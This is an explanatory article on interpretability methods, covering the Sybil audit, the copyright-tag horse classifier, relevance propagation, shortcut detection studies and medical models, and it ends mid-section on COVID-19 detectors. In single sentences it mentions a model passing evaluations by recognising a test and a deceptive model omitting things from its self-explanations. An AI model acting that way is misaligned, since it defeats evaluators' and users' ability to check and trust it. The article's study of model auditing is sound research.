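# Interpretability as an interface between people and AI models

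## What it means to call an explanation an interface

Interpretability, or explainable AI (XAI), is the study of how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. A deep neural network computes each output from millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network produced one output rather than another. Researchers therefore build explanations, which are statements, pictures or simpler models that show what an output depended on or how the model produced it. Some describe an explanation as an interface, meaning the method and display through which a person queries a model and reads the results.

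Sybil, a deep learning model for lung cancer screening, illustrates why people would want an explanation of a model's prediction. It takes a single chest CT scan and estimates the patient's risk of lung cancer over the next six years. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans, and later studies found that its predictions held up in other populations and settings. But Sybil overestimated the risk for one patient whose case was benign. Comparing predictions with patients' later health can reveal such errors and, over many patients, give an accuracy score, but the score cannot show what raised this patient's estimate. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2026) traced half of the predicted risk to two ECG electrodes on the skin of the patient's chest.

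To find this out, the auditors used a generative image model to redraw the regions of the scan that Sybil's attention mechanism (the part of the network that weights some areas of the input above others) had picked out. The model redrew those regions as they would most probably look, which removes rare objects, and the auditors ran Sybil again on the altered scans. They guess that Sybil had learned to associate the electrodes with critical illness. The electrodes would then be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the copyright tag that one image classifier used to recognise horses.

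Correct predictions can hide the same sort of fault. Sybil correctly gave a high risk to a patient who had cancer, so the case counts towards its accuracy. But the contributions of the tumours cancelled out to roughly zero, and the high risk came from the background of the scan.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that scores fall short, and people need explanations, when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something they care about. For example, nobody can list in advance every object that might turn up on a scanner table, so nobody can write a test for each. They also thought that many systems need no explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does little harm when it errs, and engineers have studied aircraft collision avoidance so thoroughly that people trust it without an explanation.

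### From an explanation to a test

"Half of this risk came from the electrodes" is a claim about what one output depended on, and it implies what Sybil should output for scans it has not yet processed. If the electrodes were removed, the risk should drop by about half. If they stayed and an irrelevant patch of lung were redrawn, the risk should hardly change. Researchers call a changed input of this sort a counterfactual, and they use "intervention" for a deliberate change made to find out what causes what. Anyone who can run the model can make these changes and read the new output, and if removing the electrodes leaves the risk the same, the explanation is false. People can therefore test an explanation as they would other empirical claims, by proposing a cause, working out what else would follow from it, and checking. This is the core of the case for explanations as an interface, because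 they let people test a prediction in as many ways as they can think of, rather than only by comparing it with the outcome.

If the redrawn patches differ from real healthy tissue in some way that Sybil detects, a fall in predicted risk may come from that difference rather than from the intended change. To check for this, Sobieski and colleagues showed two radiologists 40 small blocks of scan, half of them real healthy tissue and half redrawn where a nodule (a small lump in the lung) had been. The radiologists told them apart 57% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. Redrawing random patches of lung also left Sybil's output almost unchanged. Both checks support the method inside the lung but don't directly test it on objects outside the body. A second scan of the same patient with the electrodes off would test the claim without the image generator.

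People who can ask a model such questions put the answers to three uses:

- To diagnose is to find a fault in the model, as with the electrodes.
- To validate is to check the model against what experts already know: Sybil reacted more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes of the lungs than to the same nodules lower down, in line with clinical risk models.
- To learn is to take from the model something that the experts did not know.

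*AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in the sciences, has a similar list (confirming knowledge, discovering it, and shaping the model's behaviour) and warns that explanations can also generate false knowledge. The risk is greatest in the third use, where no expert can notice the mistake.

### Four versions of the idea

In 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, used "interface" for anything that is both an accurate proxy for a decision maker and comprehensible to people. These requirements tend to conflict, because an accurate proxy for a complicated model is likely to be complicated too. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) also uses the word but relaxes the accuracy requirement, so an explanation must convey something important about the model's behaviour but need not capture all of it.

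Kris Sankaran, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, treats this as a design problem. Sankaran's *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2024) calls for systematic study of the "human-model interface" and borrows two measures from research on human-computer interaction. The gulf of execution is the distance between having a question and getting the system to respond to it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between seeing the response and understanding it. In the Sybil audit, the gulf of execution was wide because answering "what if these objects were not there?" required a generative model that could redraw a three-dimensional scan. The gulf of evaluation was narrower. The method marked two regions and attributed a share of the risk to them, but a person still had to look closely to recognise electrodes. Narrow gulfs make an interface pleasant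 to use but don't make its answers true. Sankaran therefore also asks for faithfulness, which means showing more of the model, and compares it to the way a good chart shows more of the data.

In *Beyond interpretability*, an invited talk at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued that building explanation tools is not enough and that researchers must also study AI systems as scientific objects, both in isolation and together with people. The goal was an imperfect but useful language through which people could learn from AI. Kim's example, according to AIhub's report of the talk (2022), was move 37 of a game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called AlphaGo's move very strange, but it turned the game, and nobody could ask the program how it had arrived at the move.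 Kim placed the move among the concepts that machines have and people lack, and wanted a language that would expand the set of concepts they share.

This came from disappointment with existing tools, whose failures Kim listed in an essay for DeepLearning.AI at the end of 2022. Some tools gave explanations of an untrained network that people could not tell apart from explanations of a trained one. Explanations often changed after a small change to the input that didn't affect the output, and good explanations did not necessarily improve how people used a model. Kim also warned that viewers can misread what a tool displays. When a tool highlights the outline of an elephant, a viewer will naturally conclude that the outline mattered, but the network may have responded to the skin, because researchers at the University of Tübingen had found that image networks respond to texture more than to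 shape. Kim proposed studying models as other disciplines study people, through observation, controlled experiments and "surgery" on the internals, with mathematical theory as an extra tool that is not available in the study of people.

Kim's later work takes the language more literally. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for machine concepts that have no human name. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, make the interface a conversation in which a language model tracks what the user knows and teaches accordingly. They acknowledge that controlled comparison is hard because each conversation takes its own course, and that a deceptive model could leave things out. For high-stakes safety work, they prefer methods that inspect the model's internals.

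Przemyslaw Biecek of Warsaw University of Technology and Wojciech Samek of the Technical University of Berlin start from the needs of people who build and audit models. In *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), they separate explanations that help a developer find faults from explanations that help a bank customer or patient accept or contest a decision. The developer needs a faithful explanation, even if it is complicated, while the patient needs a simple one. Their *Model Science* (2025) proposes a discipline of that name. Data science tries many models on one dataset, whereas model science would probe one trained model with many datasets, some of them synthetic. Its four pillars are Verification, Explanation, Control and Interface. Interface has a narrower sense here than in Sankaran. It covers the interactive and visual tools with which users explore "what if" questions, and it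 is meant to align users' trust with how often the model is right.

*The Case for Model Science* (2026), by Biecek, Longo and colleagues, no longer includes Interface as a pillar. Its four headings are Verify, Explore, Steer and Refine, and its new emphasis is on studying single models in depth. The paper argues that benchmarks record that a model performs well but don't explain why, and that researchers lose interest in a model once a newer one overtakes it on the leaderboard, even while millions of people still use it. It cites a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers learned much of what they know about memory from one patient, H.M., whom Brenda Milner studied for over fifty years. Averaging results over many patients would have hidden what they learned from him.

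They consider the objection that enough testing might make a system safe without anyone understanding how it works. They reply that testers can only cover situations they anticipate, and that a model may pass because it has learned to recognise a test. The Sybil audit, which Biecek co-wrote, supports the first point. Years of clinical validation had not led anyone to the electrodes, but close study of that one model did. However, the auditors found them by changing inputs and reading outputs, using Sybil's attention maps to decide where to look. Their success therefore supports better-aimed testing at least as much as knowledge of the model's inner workings.

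### The phenomenon, the model and the explanation

All of these authors want people to understand something, and it matters what. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use a notation that keeps the candidates apart. Let *f* be the phenomenon, the true relation in the world between inputs and outcomes. Let *h* be the model, which training has selected to approximate *f*. Let *g* be the explanation, which some method derives from *h*. In the Sybil case, *f* is the relation between what is in a person's chest and whether cancer follows, *h* is Sybil, and *g* is the list of regions with their shares of the risk. The three form a chain,

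*f* ← *h* ← *g*

where each arrow points from the approximation to the thing it approximates.

Each link has its own standard. Reliability is how closely the model's predictions match what happens in the world, so it concerns *h* and *f*. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model does, so it concerns *g* and *h*. The two are independent. A faithful explanation of an unreliable model is often the most useful, because it shows what to repair.

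Researchers can sometimes put a number on faithfulness. Sobieski and colleagues proposed that, for a given scan *x* with *N* nodules, Sybil's output is close to a simple sum:

*h*(*x*) ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here μ is the output for the scan with every nodule removed, *n*ᵢ is 1 if nodule *i* is present and 0 if it is not, φᵢ is the contribution of nodule *i* alone, and φᵢⱼ is the extra contribution when nodules *i* and *j* are both present. They generated all 2ᴺ versions of each scan, one for each combination of nodules, and compared Sybil's outputs with the formula. For most scans, the single contributions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and adding the pairs accounted for almost all the remaining error. However, only scans with three or more nodules could have shown the full formula to be wrong. A scan with one nodule has two versions and the formula has two terms, and with two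 nodules there are four of each, so the formula fits exactly whatever Sybil does. The formula without pairs has fewer terms, so scans with two nodules could also have shown it to be wrong.

A more common check compares an explanation with expert judgement, for example to see whether a heat map on an X-ray covers the tumour that a radiologist has outlined. Biecek and Samek object that a mismatch may occur either because the method misrepresents the model or because it correctly shows that the model doesn't use the tumour. Agreement with experts is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if we already assume that the model works as the experts do.

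The notation also separates two kinds of understanding. Understanding of a model is knowledge of *h*, such as the fact that Sybil's output depends on electrodes. Understanding with a model is knowledge of *f* gained through *h*, such as a sign of early cancer that radiologists had missed. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) argues that an explanation is fundamentally about the model and its mechanics, not the world that generated the data. Nobody would infer from the audit that electrodes cause cancer, but people are far more tempted to make the same kind of inference when the feature looks medically plausible. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness together would not justify such an inference.

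Finally, simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict a model's output, with or without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to measure it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the input would alter it. It matters to test people without an explanation too, because a doctor can predict the outputs of a good diagnostic model by making the diagnosis independently.

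### Kinds of explanation

Some models, which Sankaran calls glass boxes, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Such models can be as accurate as more complex ones. Sankaran simulated a study in which 500 participants give daily samples of their microbes, covering 144 species, and models classify participants as healthy or sick. On the raw measurements, a sparse linear model classified 78.0% of new cases correctly, compared with 86.4% for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. After Sankaran summarised each species by its trend and curvature over time, the sparse model reached 87.8%.

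Reading a glass box also has limits. Sankaran refitted the sparse models on separate portions of the data. The two versions fitted to raw measurements shared only two features, while those fitted to summaries shared 18. Someone who read one of the raw models would know exactly what *h* used but very little about *f*. Biecek and Samek also judge that as few as ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse.

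For every other model, people have to add the explanation afterwards, which is usually called post-hoc explanation. These explanations can be global, describing the model's behaviour in general, or local, describing a single output. A partial dependence plot is global because it shows the model's average prediction over the whole dataset as one input is set to each of its possible values in turn. The electrode finding is local and doesn't show how often Sybil makes the same mistake.

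Attribution is the most familiar post-hoc method. It gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for one prediction. An obvious way to compute the shares is to ask how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, but this tends to fail when the model is very confident, because the output has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, gets around this by starting from a blank reference image *x*⁰ and fading in the real image *x* step by step. For each pixel *i* it adds up the sensitivity of the output along the way:

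IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*h*(*x*⁰ + α(*x* − *x*⁰)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full image). The shares depend on the choice of reference image, and theoretical work that Sankaran reviews found that two models which behave alike near an input can still receive different attributions there.

Concept methods explain a model's predictions using ideas that people already have, because pixels are a poor vocabulary for most questions. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim helped to develop, researchers feed a network example images of a concept such as stripes and record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. From these they derive a direction that represents "striped", then test whether a prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to movement along it. A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in. It first predicts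 human labels, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those labels alone, so a user can change the wing colour from red to yellow and see whether the predicted species changes.

Researchers who study internal mechanisms try to identify which components of the network carry out each step of a computation. They typically disable or replace one component's activations and record how the output changes. Biecek and colleagues compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer a brain region's function from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. The result can be much more detailed than an attribution, though philosophers disagree about which of those details count as the model's reasoning.

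Language models have added self-explanation, in which the model says in words why it gave an answer. This kind of explanation has the narrowest gulf of execution, since the user only has to ask, but it also has the weakest connection to what it describes. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and that the explanation a user gets depends on the earlier conversation. People can still test a self-explanation like any other explanation. If a model gives an applicant's low income as its reason for refusing a loan, the same application with a higher income should get a different answer.

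## The image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs of twenty kinds of object, including boats, sofas and horses. Computer vision researchers used it for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues showed that one classifier that scored well on it had learned to recognise many of the horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

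Their title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language and do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, Hans had learned to respond to slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it. Someone had to block his view to discover this, because counting his correct answers could not have revealed it.

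The classifier was a Fisher vector model. It describes small patches of a photograph by the edges in them, summarises the patches in a long list of numbers, and computes a weighted sum of that list for each kind of object. It also summarises different parts of the frame separately, so it can learn that a pattern counts only when it appears near the bottom. The benchmark scores models by average precision, which reaches 100 for horses when every photograph with a horse ranks above every photograph without one. For horses, the Fisher vector model scored 80.45 and a deep neural network scored 81.60. For dogs, the scores were 42.28 and 76.17, so anyone comparing the two models would have looked for problems with dogs rather than horses.

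Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps, which show attributions over a photograph, with the pixels that contributed most to the output brightest. The network's heatmaps were bright over the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. The tag appeared in both the training and test photographs, so relying on it raised the model's test score.

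The heatmap could have been wrong, so the team ran three checks that did not depend on the method that drew it. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. Across all the horse photographs, the Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger proportion of those with a tag than of those without one.

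### How relevance propagation divides up an output

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which a Berlin team led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek developed in 2015. The method starts from the output score and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit holds some amount of the score, which the method calls relevance, and hands all of it down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose that unit C holds relevance 8, and that units A and B contributed 3 and 1 to its activation. A receives 3/4 of the relevance, which is 6, and B receives 1/4, which is 2. If A also feeds another unit and receives 1 from there, it holds 7 in total and divides that among the units below it. In general,

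*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *R*ᵢ is the relevance of unit *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the layer above, and the sum over *k* covers everything that feeds unit *j*. The process stops at the pixels. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score, and one can add up the pixels of a region to find how much of the score it received.

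A pixel's relevance is different from sensitivity, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Relevance fell on the ball, while sensitivity was highest in the area around it, where the ball's presence would have changed the network's output most.

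Conserving the total is useful, but it does not determine how to divide the relevance. Suppose that B had contributed −1 to C instead of 1. The formula above would then give A 12 and B −4. A common variant that counts only positive contributions would give A 8 and B 0, and the variant that the team used for the neural network's photographs would give A 16 and B −8. All three pairs add up to 8. A rule that assigned all the relevance to the top left pixel would also conserve the total, so conservation is not evidence of faithfulness. This is why the edited photographs matter so much here.

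### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

The team first noticed the tag by looking at heatmaps one at a time, which is slow and depends on a person spotting the pattern. They therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. The method computes a heatmap for every photograph of one class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size (20 by 20 cells in this study), and links each one to those most similar to it. Groups with many internal links and few links to the rest suggest that the classifier reaches the same answer in different ways.

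To find how many groups there are, the method records the links in a matrix *W*, whose entry *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they are not. *D* is the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, and *L* = *D* − *W*. If we assign a number *v*ᵢ to every heatmap, then

*v*ᵀ*Lv* = Σ (*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the links. It is zero only when linked heatmaps always have the same number, so *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for each group that is completely cut off from the others. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, which turn some of the zeros into small positive values. A sudden jump in the ordered list of eigenvalues then shows how many groups there are. (The team used a rescaled version of *L* that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

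The heatmaps for the Fisher vector model's horse photographs fell into four groups. In one group, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. When the team applied the same method to the photographs instead of the heatmaps, they found only one group. The tag covers too few pixels to make the photographs resemble each other, but it dominates the heatmaps.

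The team already knew about the tag, so finding it only tested the method. The method also revealed a problem they hadn't known about in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the team had filled the empty strips along the edges of each image by repeating the photograph's border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, the strips were mostly plain blue. Sorting the aeroplane heatmaps turned up a small group with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges, which the team had missed when they looked through the heatmaps by hand. They then tried other fillings. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without an aeroplane, strips of plain colour tended to raise the score. The team had introduced this shortcut when they filled the strips, so they could remove it by preparing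 the data differently.

### The same fault in models trained without labels

Both classifiers had learned from photographs that people had labelled. Many newer systems start from a base model that has learned from unlabelled data to represent similar images by similar lists of numbers. Developers then train small classifiers on those representations, and a shortcut in the base model can pass to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), using an extension of relevance propagation. The method assigns relevance to pairs of regions, one from each of two images, to explain why a model treats the images as similar.

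One of their base models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. Much of the similarity CLIP found between two photographs of garbage trucks came from a logo in the lower left corner of both. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every photograph, so that it no longer helped to tell the trucks apart, accuracy fell to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. The repaired model scored 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% on those with the logo. A medical version of CLIP matched chest X-rays by the lettering on them, and a COVID-19 classifier built on it gave false alarms for 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two data sources.

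Their other main example is a simple program for finding manufacturing defects, which flags a product when its picture differs too much from pictures of flawless ones. Its heatmaps covered the real defects but also a good deal of empty background. To find out why, the team added a step that converts the picture into frequencies (coarse and fine patterns of light and dark) and back again. This leaves the output unchanged but lets the team assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from the finest patterns, which implied that the program would do worse on smoother pictures. As predicted, when the team switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths them, the proportion of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures before they reached the program restored its performance.

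Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the learning methods than to the data. CLIP's training task rewards reading text, since captions often repeat text that appears in the image. Two base models trained with other methods responded to the truck and not the logo. But those models were also trained on different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning method.

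### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Successful cases cannot show how often explanations fail, because researchers can't report a shortcut they never found. To measure the failure rate, they have to plant the faults themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no signal did so more than 10% of the time. They then tested four heatmap methods, though not relevance propagation, along with the concept method TCAV and a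 method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When an image contained the tag or the stripes, the faulty models' heatmaps highlighted them. But sound models' heatmaps often highlighted the tag too, although it had almost no effect on the models' answers. Neither the heatmaps nor TCAV detected the blur, even when the researchers knew about it and tested for it. And heatmaps can't highlight the tag if none of the images a person inspects contains it.

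The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got a warning about possible shortcuts, and the others did not. These were the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
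|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model lower than people who saw none, but they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. Those who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so that explanation did not help them tell the two apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are unreliable for finding one that nobody suspects.

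Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), objecting to the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare heatmaps. On a toy task with planted stripes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the correct explanation, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.0. Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human viewer with a second model, which takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty model. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models for each kind of planted signal and kept 30 of each for the final test. On images of simple shapes, the second model's predictions from heatmaps were correct 80% of the time when the planted signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, where chance is 50%.

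The heatmaps therefore contained information about the faults that people often could not see. But the second model was trained on explanations from models with the same planted signal, correctly labelled as faulty or sound, and a person facing an unknown shortcut has no such examples. The reply weakens the evidence from Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores but does not undermine their user study.

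Later work has found shortcuts that nobody had planted, such as the fine patterns in the defect detector and the electrodes in the Sybil audit. In both cases, the researchers did more than show heatmaps to a viewer. Kauffmann and colleagues explained the defect detector's predictions in terms of frequencies instead of pixels, and the Sybil auditors redrew parts of the scan and ran the model again.

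### What an attribution cannot settle

Another objection is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

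Suppose that someone wants to know from the attribution alone whether the output changes when a certain feature changes a little. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting that it does, and specificity the probability of correctly concluding that it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its results,

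specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the possible models include functions made up of straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do. If we already know that a model is linear, for example, attributions describe it correctly.

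A model *h* with a single input shows why the theorem holds. The input's reference value is 0 and its present value is 1, with *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output, which is 1. Between these two values, the output could rise steadily, reach 1 early and stay flat, or climb to 2 and still be falling when the input reaches 1. The attribution is the same in all three cases, but a small increase in the input would raise the output in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third. The simple gradient depends only on how the model behaves very close to the present value, and it correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes. But it isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of a large change, such as erasing a tag.

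The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so the methods might still work on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at identifying which features affected the output. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data. No method did well on images, but the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a copyright tag covers many pixels. The theorem as stated does not cover relevance propagation, whose shares add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline, but this does not show that relevance propagation is any more reliable.

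*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the program Lean, about ranking features that rise and fall together. Shortcuts often rise and fall with the real feature because they appear alongside it in the training data. If two equally accurate horse classifiers depend on the tag and the horse in opposite proportions, no single ranking of the two features can be right for both. A ranking must then vary from model to model, misdescribe some models, or leave the two features unranked. This limits what people can conclude about a type of model or a dataset from one attribution, but it doesn't prevent them from finding out what a particular classifier uses.

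### From a heatmap to a diagnosis

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the direct approach of stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs. The edited horse photographs were a test of this kind. Such tests work only for features that someone has thought of altering. A heatmap can help people find those features if some of the inspected images contain the shortcut and the shortcut is visible in the way the heatmap presents the image. A tag is visible in pixels, but a blur or a fine pattern may not be. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from the Berlin institute where Müller and Samek work, describes how the developers of relevance propagation have since moved on to methods that also identify what individual neurons respond to.

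Someone also has to judge whether relying on a feature is a fault. The Fisher vector model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, which is a sensible clue in most photographs. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the picture as an aeroplane. Whether that matters depends on where people intend to use the model, so it can't be determined from a heatmap or an edited photograph alone. Adebayo and colleagues likewise leave it to subject experts to judge whether a signal is irrelevant.

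Finally, a diagnosis needs data from another source to show how much the fault lowers the model's score. Biecek and Samek distinguish levels of testing by how much the test data differ from the training data. The horse classifier had passed a test on held-out photographs from the same collection, which is where most evaluations stop. The next level uses data from another time, place or device, and the level after that uses inputs designed to make the model fail, such as the sports car with the tag. Horse photographs from another website would probably have shown a drop in the score long before anyone drew a heatmap, but people would still have had to guess the cause without the heatmap.

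## Two medical models checked against medical knowledge

Anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, but it takes medical knowledge to see that a diagnostic model relies on the wrong things. Doctors have plenty of such knowledge that didn't come from the model. Researchers have used it to check a pneumonia model that people can read directly, and COVID-19 models that they could examine only through heatmaps and altered images.

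### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because one of the readable rules produced by a less accurate method predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma.

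The rule was true of the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's lecture slides, *Transparent ML* (2017), add that asthmatics often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home, removing the treatment that had kept their risk low. The hospital needed to know how patients would fare without the care they had received, which the data did not show.

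The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have retrained the networks without asthmatics, but they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it had a single weight for asthma that people could change.

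Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a more flexible model that people could still read:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a small heat map for a pair of features. The model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. To make a prediction, one reads the height of every curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to the baseline. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve adds about 0.35 for an 86-year-old patient, which raises the risk from 10% to about 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1, which on its own raises the risk from 10% to at least 23%.

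This readability reduced accuracy little, if at all. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data.

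Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two points, and the point for "yes" was the lower one. The curve is a faithful explanation because it is part of the model's calculation. A doctor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. However, doctors had rarely sent asthmatics home, so the height of the new point has to come from medical judgement rather than the data.

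The repair may also lower the test score, since the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that learning such patterns raises a model's score on the test set. The unedited model would be the right one for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care.

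Nobody had noticed in the 1990s that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, but the curves showed both patterns. A conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, which supports the decision not to use it. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation. The curves can't confirm this, because they show how the model uses a feature, not how the pattern got into the data. Testing it would require looking at when and how these patients were treated.

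### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an X-ray

Deep networks have no such curves. In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected a problem in the training data. The groups had typically taken their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so a network could identify the patients with COVID-19 by any consistent difference between the sources.

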